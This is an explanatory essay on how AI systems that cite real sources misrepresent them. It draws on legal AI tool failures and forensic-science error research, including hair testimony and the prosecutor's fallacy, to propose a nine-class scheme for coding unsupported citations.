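# Errors in AI systems that cite real evidence: how to classify and measure them

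## How AI answers come to cite sources, and what it takes for a source to support a claim

Many AI systems that answer questions now cite web pages, research papers, court decisions or passages in a user's own files. A citation lets a reader check a statement, but it also makes the statement look as if somebody has already checked it. Sometimes the source is real, the link works and the topic is right, but the source does not support the sentence it is cited for. Finding this kind of error requires reading the source.

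In 2025, for example, Duane Youngblood's attorney asked a federal court in Pennsylvania to dismiss a defamation suit against him. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a study of AI errors in court filings, reproduces a passage in which the attorney claims that the court in *Blackwell v. Eskin* "emphasized" that a plaintiff must show the precise defamatory content and origin of a statement, even where the statement is embarrassing or upsetting. The citation leads to a real Pennsylvania Superior Court decision about defamation.

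Judge Kelly's opinion in *Blackwell v. Eskin* (2007) concerns a former basketball player who sued a sportscaster over a remark about a theft. The player, a public figure, lost because he could not show actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the remark was false or recklessly disregarded its falsity. The appeal was not decided on what the sportscaster had said. The closest match to the attorney's sentence is a line Kelly quotes from an older case, that it is not enough for the victim to "be embarrassed or annoyed", since he must have suffered grave harm to his standing. That rule is about how much harm counts, while the rule in the attorney's filing is about identifying the words and the speaker, and does not appear in the opinion. The page reference is also wrong. The filing cites pages 1128–29, but in a copy of the opinion with marked page breaks, the line about embarrassment is on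 page 1125, and page 1128 deals with interference with contracts.

In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), Judge William Stickman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania struck briefs that he presumed generative AI had written. He found invented quotations in them, including some credited to his own earlier opinion in *Blackwell*. He later ordered the attorney to pay more than $76,000 in legal fees, ChurchLeaders reported in *TD Jakes Defamation Lawsuit Update*. Stickman did not name an AI tool in his order, so it is unclear from the order whether the software had access to the text of *Blackwell*. That matters because AI systems produce citations in different ways.

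### From memory to repeated search

A language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text how to continue text. When a user asks a question and supplies nothing else, the model composes an answer from patterns it learned in training. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) call this the "closed-book" setting in *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of AI research tools for lawyers. If the user asks for the year of an obscure court decision, the training text may have contained little or nothing about it, and the model can produce a realistic year that may or may not be right. The model generates the case name, volume and page number of a reference in the same way, and no step checks whether the reference exists.

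In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds documents whose text resembles the question, the system adds them to the model's prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) built a fairly typical example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), retrieved the thirty best matches for each question by keyword, and re-ranked those with a second model. The answering model received only the top five passages, and no whole articles. Text that resembles the question isn't always relevant to it. Magesh and colleagues point out that in law, a rule in very similar words may belong to another jurisdiction or period.

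Deep research agents repeat the search many times and then write a long report. According to OpenAI's *Deep research* documentation, the model can search the web, open a page and find something within a page, and a task can take tens of minutes. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that all the major providers offer such a mode.

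A deep research system often consists of several models with separate jobs. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe the usual arrangement in open-source systems. A "searcher" condenses the retrieved pages into summaries and snippets, a "researcher" turns those into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. They compare the process to a game of telephone. The orchestrator may be working from notes on a summary of a page, but it cites the page itself.

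AI systems add citations at different stages. Some write the answer first and then look for documents that agree with it, which can introduce errors of its own. Others give the model the retrieved documents and have it cite them as it writes. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a research system with a separate agent for citations. Anthropic also offers developers a feature that splits the documents they supply into sentences and returns the model's claims with the passages cited for them.

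Whatever the system's design, the basic unit of a cited AI answer is the *citation pair*, which is one claim in the answer together with one source cited for it. A claim with three links makes three pairs. In OpenAI's format, a web citation consists of an address and two numbers marking where the cited part of the answer begins and ends. Google's format links a segment of the answer to one or more web sources.

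Identifying the claim in a pair can take some work. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer about the biggest penguin in the world, in which the citation is attached to the single word "tallest". The source has to support the whole claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, so a page that merely contains the word is not enough.

### Existence, support, truth and use

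Developers and vendors of AI systems that cite sources often call the answers "grounded", but the word has several meanings. Google applies it to a response that its model has built on search results. Magesh and colleagues note that computer scientists use it for an answer that keeps to the documents supplied, even if those are poor or irrelevant. Magesh and colleagues' own legal usage also requires that the documents be the right authorities. The term can obscure four separate questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the model actually used the source.

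Software can usually determine whether a cited source exists. Rao and colleagues had a program request each cited web address and, if the request failed, look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and has since gone offline. If it has none, the page probably never existed. But *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research questions, describes a first pass that counted records as missing when the database was only limiting the rate of requests. This error inflated the number of fabricated references more than tenfold.

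A system can also be designed so that its citations never point to something that doesn't exist. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, citations are guaranteed to "contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This ensures that the cited passage exists, but not that it supports the claim.

Support is harder to check because a person or a program has to read the source. A source *supports* a claim if a careful reader of the source alone would accept the claim as stated. "As stated" means that a study in mice does not support a sentence about patients, even if the sentence is otherwise accurate. "Alone" excludes the reader's own knowledge and the other sources in the answer. If a sentence compares two countries and cites one national report for each, neither report supports the sentence by itself. *Citation recall*, the usual measure in research on AI citations, is more lenient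 on this point because it requires only that the sources attached to a sentence support it together.

Whether a claim is true is separate from whether its source supports it. If a model accurately reports a document that is wrong, the answer is false even though the citation supports it. A model can also produce a true statement from memory and cite a document that has nothing to do with it.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* only if the document supports the claim and had a causal influence on it. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves one document that gives Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. Only the first document supports the answer "Berlin", and the model could have given that answer without either. If the model cites the first document, the reader cannot tell from the answer and the link whether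 the document shaped the answer or the model added the citation afterwards.

Whether the system used a cited source to produce its answer matters more for some purposes than for others. A reader who wants to confirm one sentence only needs the source to support it. But if a reader trusts the answer because the source is trustworthy, the system must also have used the source, since a source that played no part in the answer adds no credibility to it. Knowing whether the system used the source is also relevant to judging whether it will follow its documents in future when they disagree with its memory.

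A claim can be true or false whether or not the cited source supports it, and the work of Magesh and colleagues includes an example of each of the four combinations. They made up the two examples with true claims to illustrate their categories, while the two with false claims come from Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool for lawyers.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | The US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that established the right | The "undue burden" test governs abortion restrictions, citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes the test; the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2022 |
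| **The source does not support it** | The US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Judge Luther A. Wilgarten wrote the opinion in *Luther v. Locke*, citing that real case; another judge wrote it, and Wilgarten is fictional |

All four sources exist, so a program that tests links would pass every cell. A grader who checks only whether answers are right would pass the *Miranda* citation. A checker who only compares the claim with the source would pass *Reynolds*, because someone reading that case alone can't learn that the law has changed. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is false or if it wrongly asserts that a source supports it, which covers three of the four cells. That rule is sensible for lawyers, who can be hurt by any of the three, but it makes the resulting figure hard to compare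 with one from a study that counts only missing sources or only unsupported claims.

The *Blackwell* sentence is a claim about what a court emphasized, so the lack of support in the opinion also makes the sentence false. If the attorney had written only that plaintiffs must identify the defamatory words, and cited *Blackwell*, the citation would still have failed, but the rule might have been correct because of some other authority. Much AI writing takes this second form, stating a claim and linking to a source without describing what the source says.

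### The shift hypothesis

Requiring AI systems to cite real sources may do less good than it seems to if it removes only the errors that are easiest to detect. The *shift hypothesis* is that requiring sources replaces fabrication with misinterpretation without lowering the total number of errors. Under this hypothesis, a model that would once have invented a case now cites the closest real one it can find and misinterprets it to fit the claim.

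Citation errors may plausibly shift from references that do not exist to real references that do not support the claim. Retrieval gives the model text, but the model still has to read the text correctly, condense it and match it to a claim, and deep research systems repeat those steps several times. Developers can also guarantee working references far more easily than correct readings, so they are likely to fix the references first. *OpenBioRQ* is consistent with this, since almost all the biomedical references in it exist but some of the real ones do not support their claims. Common ways of counting errors would miss such a shift. When Liu and colleagues tracked citation errors across generations of ChatGPT, they counted court cases that do not exist or whose name and number do not match, and they note that this count leaves out real cases cited for the wrong point.

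On the other hand, retrieval can reduce errors by giving the model the relevant text when it finds the right page. Magesh and colleagues found fewer hallucinations in legal tools with retrieval than in GPT-4 without it. Their definition of hallucination includes both false statements and false claims that a source supports a statement, so the result is evidence about total errors as well as fabrication. However, the commercial tools differed from GPT-4 in more than retrieval, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Search has not eliminated fabrication either, since Rao and colleagues found that models with search still produced web addresses that had apparently never existed.

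The hypothesis contains two separate claims, one about the mix of errors and one about the total. The mix could shift toward misinterpretation while the total falls, which would be an improvement. Examples of real sources that fail to support the claims citing them, however many, cannot show whether the total has fallen, because they provide no comparison. A comparison would require running the same model on the same questions, with and without the requirement to cite, and counting every kind of error in both sets of answers. The errors would have to be counted by claim, since an answer without citations has no pairs of claims and citations to score.

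A lower total would not show how much harm remains, either. Magesh and colleagues consider a real but misleading citation potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because it is subtler and the reader has to open the source, understand it and compare it with the claim. *OpenBioRQ* makes the same point about medical references, but presents it as an argument about trust in sources and offers no evidence about patients.

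### Why forensic science is a useful comparison

Forensic science has long dealt with experts who misread genuine evidence. When a fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print, both items are real, so any error lies in the reading. Researchers can measure such errors by collecting prints themselves, giving examiners pairs whose origin the researchers know, and scoring the conclusions. This is called a *black-box study* because the score ignores the examiner's reasoning. The same design could test AI citations, with claims and sources in place of prints, but the comparison is weak in two ways. First, researchers know whether two prints come from the same finger, but whether a source supports a claim depends on how a careful reader interprets a sentence, and careful readers differ. When Hirsch and colleagues had pairs of people label the same 50 sentences for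 citation errors, a third person had to settle the disagreements. Second, an examiner only judges items that someone else supplies, while an AI system picks the source and writes the claim, so it can make errors in both steps that an examiner can't.

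## How forensic science classifies its own errors

A fingerprint examiner can compare two prints correctly and then exaggerate the result in court, and a prosecutor can misquote an accurate laboratory report. Both errors mislead the jury about real evidence, and better training in comparing prints wouldn't prevent either. John Morgan's *Forensic Testimony Archaeology* (2023) bases its classification of forensic errors on the difference between errors that practitioners make while examining evidence and errors that people make when they communicate or use the findings.

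### Five types of error

Morgan studied exonerations, in which the legal system clears a convicted person at least partly because of new evidence of innocence. He coded 1,391 forensic examinations in 34 disciplines, drawn from 732 cases that the National Registry of Exonerations, a US archive, had classified as involving false or misleading forensic evidence. These figures come from *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023), a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the US government agency that commissioned the work. His five types are errors in reports, in identification or classification, in testimony, by officers of the court, and in evidence handling.

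A report error misstates the scientific basis of an examination, often by leaving something out. In blood typing, for example, if a stain mixes fluids from a victim and an attacker, the victim's blood-group substances can mask the attacker's. If the report says which men could have left the stain but doesn't mention masking, it may rule out men whom the test could not rule out.

An examiner makes an identification or classification error by linking a trace to the wrong person or object, or by putting it in the wrong category. In the Central Park jogger case, the hair expert Nicholas Petraco testified that hairs found on the defendant Kevin Richardson could have come from the victim. An FBI unit chief later said the hairs were not suitable for comparison (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, 2023). If the unit chief was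 right, Petraco's comparison was wrong even though his wording was cautious.

In a testimony error, the expert presents a result in a misleading way, for example by giving it the wrong statistical weight. At the trial of Jimmy Ray Bromgard, a hair analyst testified to made-up statistics. A judge or lawyer can also make this kind of error, which Morgan classes under officers of the court. Kevin Martin pleaded guilty after an FBI report that stayed within the limits of the science, but the prosecutor told the court that the FBI technician "is prepared to say it was Kevin Martin's hair".

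The evidence handling category covers evidence that nobody collected, examined or reported. *The Contribution of Forensic and Expert Evidence to DNA Exoneration Cases* (Cole, Meterko and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of Larry Holdren, who asked for a DNA test of a rape kit that the hospital had destroyed within three months of collecting it.

Morgan found at least one error in 891 of the 1,391 examinations. In 97 of the 732 cases he found no forensic error, although the Registry had flagged them. The disciplines differ greatly in how many examinations had an error and in how many had a wrong identification or classification.

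| Discipline | Examinations | With any error | With a wrong identification or classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized drugs | 130 | 100% | 100% |
| Bitemarks | 44 | 77% | 73% |
| Serology (mostly blood typing) | 204 | 68% | 26% |
| Firearms | 66 | 39% | 26% |
| Hair comparison | 143 | 59% | 20% |
| Latent fingerprints | 87 | 46% | 18% |
| DNA | 64 | 64% | 14% |
| Forensic pathology | 136 | 46% | 13% |

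In 129 of the 130 drug examinations, the error came from a testing kit used in the field, not a laboratory. The 100% figure also results from how the sample was selected, since a kit that correctly detects a drug gives nobody grounds for an exoneration. In serology, most errors involved testimony, failures to follow good practice, or defense lawyers who did not recognize evidence that could have helped their clients. Almost all the fingerprint errors involved fraud or uncertified examiners who clearly violated basic standards.

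Morgan concludes that most errors related to forensic evidence were not wrong identifications or classifications by forensic scientists. The phrase "by forensic scientists" is an important limit on that claim. For the fourteen disciplines with separate figures, the percentages work out to roughly 740 examinations with an error, and about half of those included a wrong identification or classification. Without the drug cases, the share falls to about four in ten, so most of the remaining flawed examinations had only other kinds of error. Bitemark comparison is the clear exception. Its identifications were usually wrong, and the examiners were almost always independent consultants working outside any forensic organization.

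### Overstated testimony about hair

Morgan's category for testimony errors covers any misleading presentation of a result. The FBI used narrower categories when it reviewed decades of its own examiners' testimony about hair evidence.

In microscopic hair comparison, an examiner compares a hair from a crime scene with around 50 hairs from a known person, looking at more than 20 features. Hairs from one head vary, and hairs from different people can look alike. An examiner can say that a person could be the source of a hair, but not how many other people could be, because nobody knows how many people share a given set of features.

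Between 2009 and 2012, three people were exonerated after DNA tests contradicted FBI hair examiners. The FBI and the Justice Department then agreed on the limits of the science with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), according to NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*. Under this agreement, examiners made an error if they stated or implied that a hair came from one person to the exclusion of all others. They also made an error if they gave a probability, or an opinion about how rare a match was, that could lead jurors to believe valid statistics existed. A third error was using their own experience as a substitute for statistics, for example by saying that they had examined thousands of hairs and never found two from different people that looked alike. Each of these still counted as an error if the examiner added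 that hair comparison is not an exact science.

By 2015 the reviewers had found errors in 257 of 268 trial transcripts (96%), including 33 of the 35 from cases that ended in a death sentence. Of the 28 FBI analysts involved, 26 had given testimony or written reports with errors, according to NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015), a joint announcement with the FBI. By 2018 the reviewers had found errors in 450 of 484 transcripts (93%), with four or five erroneous statements in a typical transcript. The FBI has not published how many errors were of each of the three kinds, but an analysis it commissioned shows that unfounded probabilities were the most common kind in testimony.

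These figures measure how often testimony went beyond the science, as Cole and colleagues explain, though some headlines treated them as the share of hair comparisons that were wrong. An examiner can exaggerate a correct comparison or describe a wrong one in careful language. *Hair Microscopy* (2018), a paper from the Committee for Public Counsel Services, the Massachusetts public defender agency, reports that when the FBI used DNA to check hairs its examiners had called similar, 11% came from different people. That rate is a serious problem for evidence that can send someone to prison, but it is far below 96%.

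The same review found errors in only 856 of 1,729 written laboratory reports, about half. Emerson Stevens's case shows how an examiner can claim more at trial than in the written report. The FBI examiner Myron Scholberg wrote that a hair was like the victim's and "could have originated from her". He repeated this in court but added that the hair had "a unique pattern". According to the prosecutor's summary, he also said that two people were unlikely to have hair he couldn't tell apart.

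Cole and colleagues think the most plausible reason for the gap between testimony and reports is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. They add that testimony is longer than a report, which leaves more room for errors, and that the reports may come largely from cases that ended in plea bargains. Nobody outside the review knows which cases the reports came from, so we can't attribute the gap to courtroom pressure alone.

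Testimony within the agreed limits can also mislead, because a jury may take it to mean more than it does. At Steven Avery's 1985 trial, an analyst called a hair "consistent" with the victim's but conceded that she could say only that a common source was "not impossible". Of 118 exoneration cases in which hair evidence pointed to the defendant, Cole and colleagues classed the evidence as appropriate by the FBI's criteria in 63 and as erroneous in 55. They conclude that appropriate testimony was just as damaging. The counts show that careful wording did not prevent wrongful convictions, but not that careful and exaggerated testimony are equally dangerous. That comparison depends on how often examiners gave each kind in all trials, including those that reached the right verdict.

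### Right about the source, wrong about what happened

An expert can also describe a result accurately and then use it to answer a different question. In 1998 Cook, Evett and colleagues proposed a hierarchy of propositions, which separates three levels of question. A source-level question is about where a trace came from, such as whose DNA is under a victim's fingernails. An activity-level question is about what somebody did, such as whether the victim scratched that person in a struggle. An offence-level question is about whether the person committed the crime. The court decides that last question because it can depend on matters such as consent or intent, which no trace can establish.

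In the Canadian case of Corey Robinson, an expert confused the levels. Lécuyer, Urima and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory research*, report that everyone in the case accepted that Robinson's DNA was under the victim's fingernails. The expert then treated this finding as evidence of how the DNA got there, which contributed to a wrongful conviction. The laboratory result was correct, so repeating the test would not have revealed the mistake.

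Strong evidence about a source can be weak evidence about an activity. Suppose that one unrelated person in a million has the DNA profile found under the nails. A match is certain if the DNA is the suspect's, so it is a million times more probable than if the DNA is an unrelated person's. Statisticians call this comparison a *likelihood ratio*. Now suppose, with invented figures, that a person's DNA turns up under someone's nails in 60% of cases after a struggle and in 20% after an evening spent together. The same finding is then only three times more probable after a struggle than after an evening together. To answer the activity-level question, the expert needs to know how DNA transfers and how long it persists, which the profile doesn't show.

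Lécuyer and colleagues examined 92 officially recognized wrongful convictions in Canada and found that science played a part in 30. They attribute 28 of these to misinterpretation of reliable results and two to errors in the analysis itself, both from the same drug-testing laboratory. (They give 28 of 30 as 97%, but it is 93%.) This resembles Morgan's finding but does not confirm it, because the categories differ. Lécuyer and colleagues count a pathologist's misreading of an injury as an error of interpretation, while Morgan could count it as a wrong classification. One discredited pathologist, Charles Smith, also accounts for more than 30% of the Canadian cases involving science.

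### The prosecutor's fallacy

People can easily misread a match even when everyone keeps to the source level. At the trial of Santae Tribble, an FBI analyst said that hairs from the crime "matched in all microscopic characteristics" with Tribble's, and that he had very rarely seen hairs from two people with the same characteristics. The prosecutor then told the jury there was "one chance, perhaps for all we know, in 10 million" that the hair was someone else's. *Bad Hair* (Garrett, 2016) reports that later DNA tests showed that none of the 13 hairs was Tribble's and that they came from three other people and a dog.

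The prosecutor had no basis for the figure, and even a well-founded figure for how rarely such hairs occur would not have justified the claim. Such a figure measures how probable a match is if the hair came from somebody else. The prosecutor was talking about how probable it is that a matching hair came from somebody else. Treating the first probability as the second is the *prosecutor's fallacy*.

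Suppose one person in 1,000 has hair that an examiner can't tell apart from the hair at a crime scene. The suspect has such hair, and so do about 500 of the 500,000 other people who could have left it. If nothing else points to the suspect, the probability that the hair is the suspect's is 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. Someone who commits the prosecutor's fallacy would put it at 99.9%.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. Here the odds start at 1 to 500,000 and the likelihood ratio is 1,000, so the match raises them to 1 to 500. If other evidence had already narrowed the possible sources to the suspect and 19 others, all equally likely, the same match would raise the odds from 1 to 19 to 1,000 to 19, a probability of about 98%. The hair evidence is equally strong in both situations, but the result also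 depends on the other evidence, which the hair examiner usually can't assess.

### How well the categories hold up

All of Morgan's cases ended in exoneration, and the Registry had already flagged every one of them for its forensic evidence. His finding that 64% of examinations contained an error is therefore not an error rate for forensic science. Measuring that rate takes tests with known answers. The finding also can't show that the errors caused the convictions, because there is no control group showing how often the same errors occur in correct convictions. The 500 examinations without an error can't serve as that control group, because they come from the same set of exonerations. The National Institute of Justice notes that the criminologist Jon Gould speaks of factors in wrongful convictions instead of causes because such a control group is missing.

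The FBI review provides a comparison group for exoneration cases. It covered convictions whether or not a court later cleared the defendant, and 93% of the transcripts contained overstatements. Cole and colleagues looked at 19 exonerations involving FBI hair evidence and found overstatements in 16, or 84%. Overstatement was no more common in these cases than in FBI testimony generally, so its frequency in exonerations is poor evidence that exaggerated testimony convicts innocent people. This doesn't show that exaggeration is harmless, because there were only 19 cases and many lacked full transcripts.

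The categories also overlap. Tribble's case fits three of Morgan's types because the analyst linked the hairs to the wrong man and overstated how rare such a match was, and the prosecutor added an invented probability. Samuel Gross and Michael Shaffer, who analyzed the Registry's data before Morgan, could not tell one type of forensic error from another in some cases.

Researchers have disagreed about whether forensic evidence contributed to a conviction. LaPorte (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions and DNA Exonerations*, cautions that this judgment is partly subjective. LaPorte pointed out discrepancies between two archives, and Cole, Meterko and colleagues then compared the records of those two and a third. They found conflicting answers for 46 of about 350 exonerations based on DNA. The researchers eventually decided that forensic evidence had contributed in 39 of the 46. Some of the disagreement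 came from missing information and some from differing definitions. For example, the Registry had not been counting testimony that a hair was merely "consistent with" a suspect's, but now does.

Definitions also determine who can be responsible for a forensic error. In the case of Kenneth Kagonyera, DNA tests excluded all five men charged with a murder, but the results never reached their lawyers, and all five pleaded guilty. Cole, Meterko and colleagues do not count this as a forensic contribution, because they have no evidence that the laboratory withheld the results. Morgan's classification could include it, because it covers errors by prosecutors and unreported evidence. Whether testimony counts as an error also depends on which period's standards are applied. Morgan found that most of the errors in hair testimony met the standards of the time and count as errors only under current ones.

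Reviewers who share a definition can still apply it differently. The FBI's reviewers initially found no error in the testimony in Joseph Sledge's case, but the Innocence Project and NACDL objected to the statement that hairs were "microscopically alike in all respects". Before learning of this dispute, Cole and colleagues had marked the same testimony as giving an unfounded probability, but because of a different sentence.

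The totals also depend on how many labels a case can carry, which anyone classifying AI citation errors must also decide. The FBI's reviewers examined each transcript statement by statement and could record all three kinds of overstatement in one case. In their hair study, Cole and colleagues gave each case a single label, generally the most serious that applied. They counted a case with both a claim of uniqueness and an invented probability only as a claim of uniqueness, so their totals understate how common invented probabilities were in their cases.

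## A classification of errors in answers that cite real sources

To cite a source properly, an AI system has to choose it, connect a claim to it, read it correctly and conclude no more than it supports. The nine classes of error below follow those steps in order and exclude fabricated sources. The last column gives the closest parallel in forensic science, using Morgan's types where one fits.

| Class | Definition | Closest forensic parallel |
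|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable source | The source supports the claim but is too weak, too old or of the wrong kind for it | Reliance on a weak method, such as a drug test kit used in the field |
| Missing evidence | The source supports the claim, but the answer lacks other evidence that would change how a reader takes it | Evidence handling: evidence that nobody collected, examined or reported |
| Misattribution | The claim comes from a different source that the system read | Evidence handling: mixed-up samples (a partial parallel) |
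| Wrong location or altered quotation | The source supports the claim, but the page reference is wrong or the quoted words differ from the original | A lawyer's misquotation of a laboratory report; none for a wrong page |
| Invented content | Neither the cited source nor any other the system read contains the claim | Testimony: made-up statistics |
| Misinterpretation | The claim starts from something in the source and distorts it | Wrong identification or classification |
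| Inference beyond the source | The claim reports the source correctly, then adds a conclusion that the source does not support | Treating a finding about where a trace came from as proof of what somebody did |
| Overstated certainty | The claim matches the source except that it is more definite | Testimony: exaggerated hair matches |
| Sources wrongly combined | Each part of the claim is correct, but the sources do not support the way the claim joins them | None, since Morgan coded each examination separately |

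Unsuitable sources, missing evidence and wrong locations can all occur even when the source supports the claim, so a checker who looks only for support will miss them.

### Choosing the sources

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified Misguidance* that one model may cite a government health agency and another a personal wellness blog on the same medical question. If the blog contains the claim, the citation passes a test for support, but the blog is an unsuitable source for medical advice. It might be good enough for a question about cooking, so a coder has to judge whether the source suits the claim. Similarly, a police officer can accurately report a positive result from a field drug kit, but the kit is too unreliable to establish what the substance is. The National Institute of Justice lists reliance on such tests without laboratory confirmation among the factors associated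 with wrongful convictions.

Missing evidence is harder to notice because nothing in the citation is wrong. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) asked a system what sentences a court had given two defendants, M. Cooper and Y. Nelson. The system correctly answered that Cooper got four years but left out Nelson's three-year sentence because it was not in the passages the system had retrieved. A system can also find a relevant passage and not use it. Readers can detect this only if they have a record of what the system read.

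A coder can tell the two classes apart by asking how an editor would repair the answer. The editor would replace an unsuitable source, but if evidence is missing, would keep the cited source and add another. An overruled court decision cited for current law would need replacing, so it is an unsuitable source. Magesh and colleagues note that an overruled case may still help a lawyer begin research, so the judgment also depends on what the reader needs.

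The missing evidence must be outside the cited source. Lexis+ AI stated that a new Missouri law made unauthorized camping on state land a misdemeanor, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The Missouri Supreme Court struck down the law in that case. Nobody who read *Byrd* would accept the claim, so the error is a misinterpretation.

### Connecting the claim to a source

Westlaw's AI research tool stated that a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes certain filing deadlines jurisdictional, which roughly means that a court cannot excuse a late filing. The rules contain no such paragraph. Magesh and colleagues list this among the tool's fabrications but add that the statement seems to come from a 1996 court decision the tool had retrieved. If so, the error is a misattribution, because the tool credited a claim from the decision to the rules.

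People make this error too. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper on organic materials in electronic devices that cites a study of how male moths choose mates. A fault in the system that links references to articles had attached the moth study to thousands of unrelated papers. The intended citation was presumably to a relevant article.

When a claim appears in the cited document but on a different page from the one cited, only the location is wrong. Lawyers call a reference to a specific page a pincite, and Liu and colleagues put wrong pincites in a separate category in their study of court filings. A quotation whose wording has changed but whose meaning has not is a similar error. If the source doesn't support the claim even with the page number and quotation marks removed, the error is more serious.

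Invented content does not come from anything the system read. Leung and colleagues asked their system to summarize the medical history of a patient, K. Mendoza, from hospital records. According to the records, he had been generally healthy before his symptoms began. The system added a history of Parkinson's disease with tremors, which appeared nowhere in the retrieved passages.

To tell invented content from misinterpretation, a coder looks for the passage the claim came from, which must share more than a topic with the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test of whether language models can check legal citations, warns that a legal claim can share vocabulary and facts with a case that does not support it. In the Youngblood filing, for example, the cited opinion in *Blackwell v. Eskin* is about defamation but has no passage resembling the claimed rule. The rule may have been invented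 or misattributed, depending on what the software had read, which is unclear. For such claims, a coder needs the provisional label "absent from the source".

### Reading the source

Misinterpretation is the broadest class, and it is more useful with four subtypes.

A claim with a *dropped qualifier* omits a condition that limits the original statement. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI wrote that courts could in theory admit a dying declaration, a statement by someone who believes death is near, in any case that met certain conditions. The federal rule it cited allows such evidence only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases.

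In a *reversed direction* error, the claim is the opposite of what the source holds. Westlaw's tool reported that the court in *Doo v. Packwood* had found a ban on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable, but the court had overturned that finding.

A *changed detail* is a wrong population, date, name or number. Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognizing players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage describes an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. This is a changed detail rather than a misattribution because the statement comes from the cited document and only the speaker has changed.

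*Correlation read as cause* turns "people who drink coffee live longer" into "coffee lengthens life".

All four subtypes replace the source's finding with a different one, whereas an inference beyond the source keeps the finding and adds a conclusion the source doesn't draw. Liu, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a review that counted how many focus groups researchers had used in 220 papers. A later paper cited it for the claim that three groups was a "recommended" number, although the review recommended nothing. This is a misinterpretation because it turns a description into advice. If the paper had reported the counts correctly and then concluded that three groups must be enough, it would have made an inference beyond the source. The reviewers later checked 205 articles that mentioned their work and found that about half contained this kind of misreading.

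### Drawing conclusions

When an answer makes an inference beyond the source, the reader can often see the extra step because the sentence contains "so" or "therefore". The expert in Corey Robinson's case made a similar error with a correct DNA result.

Some inferences are harmless. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, use the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". If someone asks whether an animal sat on the mat, answering "yes" assumes that a cat is an animal. They concede that almost any inference can be said to need an unstated assumption. A coder therefore needs a limit, and a reasonable one is to allow the meanings of words and simple arithmetic, but no further facts about the subject.

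To identify overstated certainty, the coder removes words such as "may", "probably" and "proves" from both the source and the claim. If the two then match, the only error is in how sure the claim sounds. A dropped qualifier is a different error because it changes whom or what the claim is about. The FBI's hair examiners often overstated certainty by describing a possible match as a near-certain one.

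Sources can be wrongly combined only when a claim depends on more than one document. If an answer compares unemployment in two countries and cites a national report for each, the coder has to read the reports together. The comparison can be wrong even if both figures are correct, because one country may count everybody looking for work while the other counts only people who receive benefits.

### The order of the tests

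Hirsch and colleagues classify errors in research agents with a fixed sequence of tests that ends at the first failure. They first check whether the text that an agent received supports its sentence, and only then whether the right citations came along with it. A fixed order makes it more likely that two coders will reach the same label. For the nine classes, the following order works:

1. Split the sentence into separate claims and pair each claim with its sources.
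2. Ignoring page numbers and quotation marks, decide whether the source supports the claim. If it does, check for a wrong location or altered quotation, then an unsuitable source, then missing evidence, and stop.
3. If the claim depends on several sources, read them together. If they jointly support it, return to the checks in step 2. If each part is correct but the connection between them is not, the sources are wrongly combined.
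4. Otherwise, look for the passage from which the claim started. If the cited source has none, search the other documents the system read. The claim is a misattribution if it is there and invented content if it is not.
5. If the cited source does have such a passage, remove the words that express certainty from both texts. If they now match, the claim overstates certainty.
6. If they still differ, decide whether the claim keeps the finding and adds a conclusion, which is an inference beyond the source, or changes the finding, which is a misinterpretation.

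The first step, splitting an answer into claims, affects both how errors are classified and the error rate. Liu, Zhou and colleagues quote a sentence from a published paper that links high body-mass index to heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer, but the study it cites did not examine cancer. Their category for this error is "partial evidence". A coder who splits the sentence can instead record that the claim about cancer is absent from the source and judge the other claims separately. The sentence counts as one faulty claim out of one if left whole, and one out of four if divided by disease.

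Rounding is one of two other problems that need a rule before coding begins. In one of Liu, Zhou and colleagues' test items, a new dataset has 278 more annotations than an older one, and the citing sentence gives the difference as 300. The researchers marked this as an error, while the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated 278 and accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation. Either standard is defensible. The simplest rule is to accept a rounded figure only if a word such as "about" marks it.

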